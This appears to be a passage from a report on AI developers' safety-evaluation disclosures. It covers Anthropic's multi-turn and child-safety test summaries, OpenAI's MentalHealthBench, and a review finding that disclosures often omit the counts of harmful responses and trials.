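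Anthropic's cards also report tests of user wellbeing and multi-turn conversations. In its September 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes multi-turn results about as good as Mythos 5's, with some differences. The July summary for Claude Opus 5 adds child safety tests, on which Anthropic found performance comparable to Opus 4.8's. For Claude Sonnet 5, in June, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats. These summaries compare models with their predecessors and give no coverage figure for user profiles or conversation histories. Either company may calculate such figures without publishing them.

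Developers sometimes acknowledge a gap in the range of situations tested. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests of AI in mental health focused on emergencies, which left it unclear how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the new benchmark.

Developers' reports often omit even simple counts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. None gave the correlation between trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Because the card did not give how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a reader cannot work out how often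 a user would have received one.
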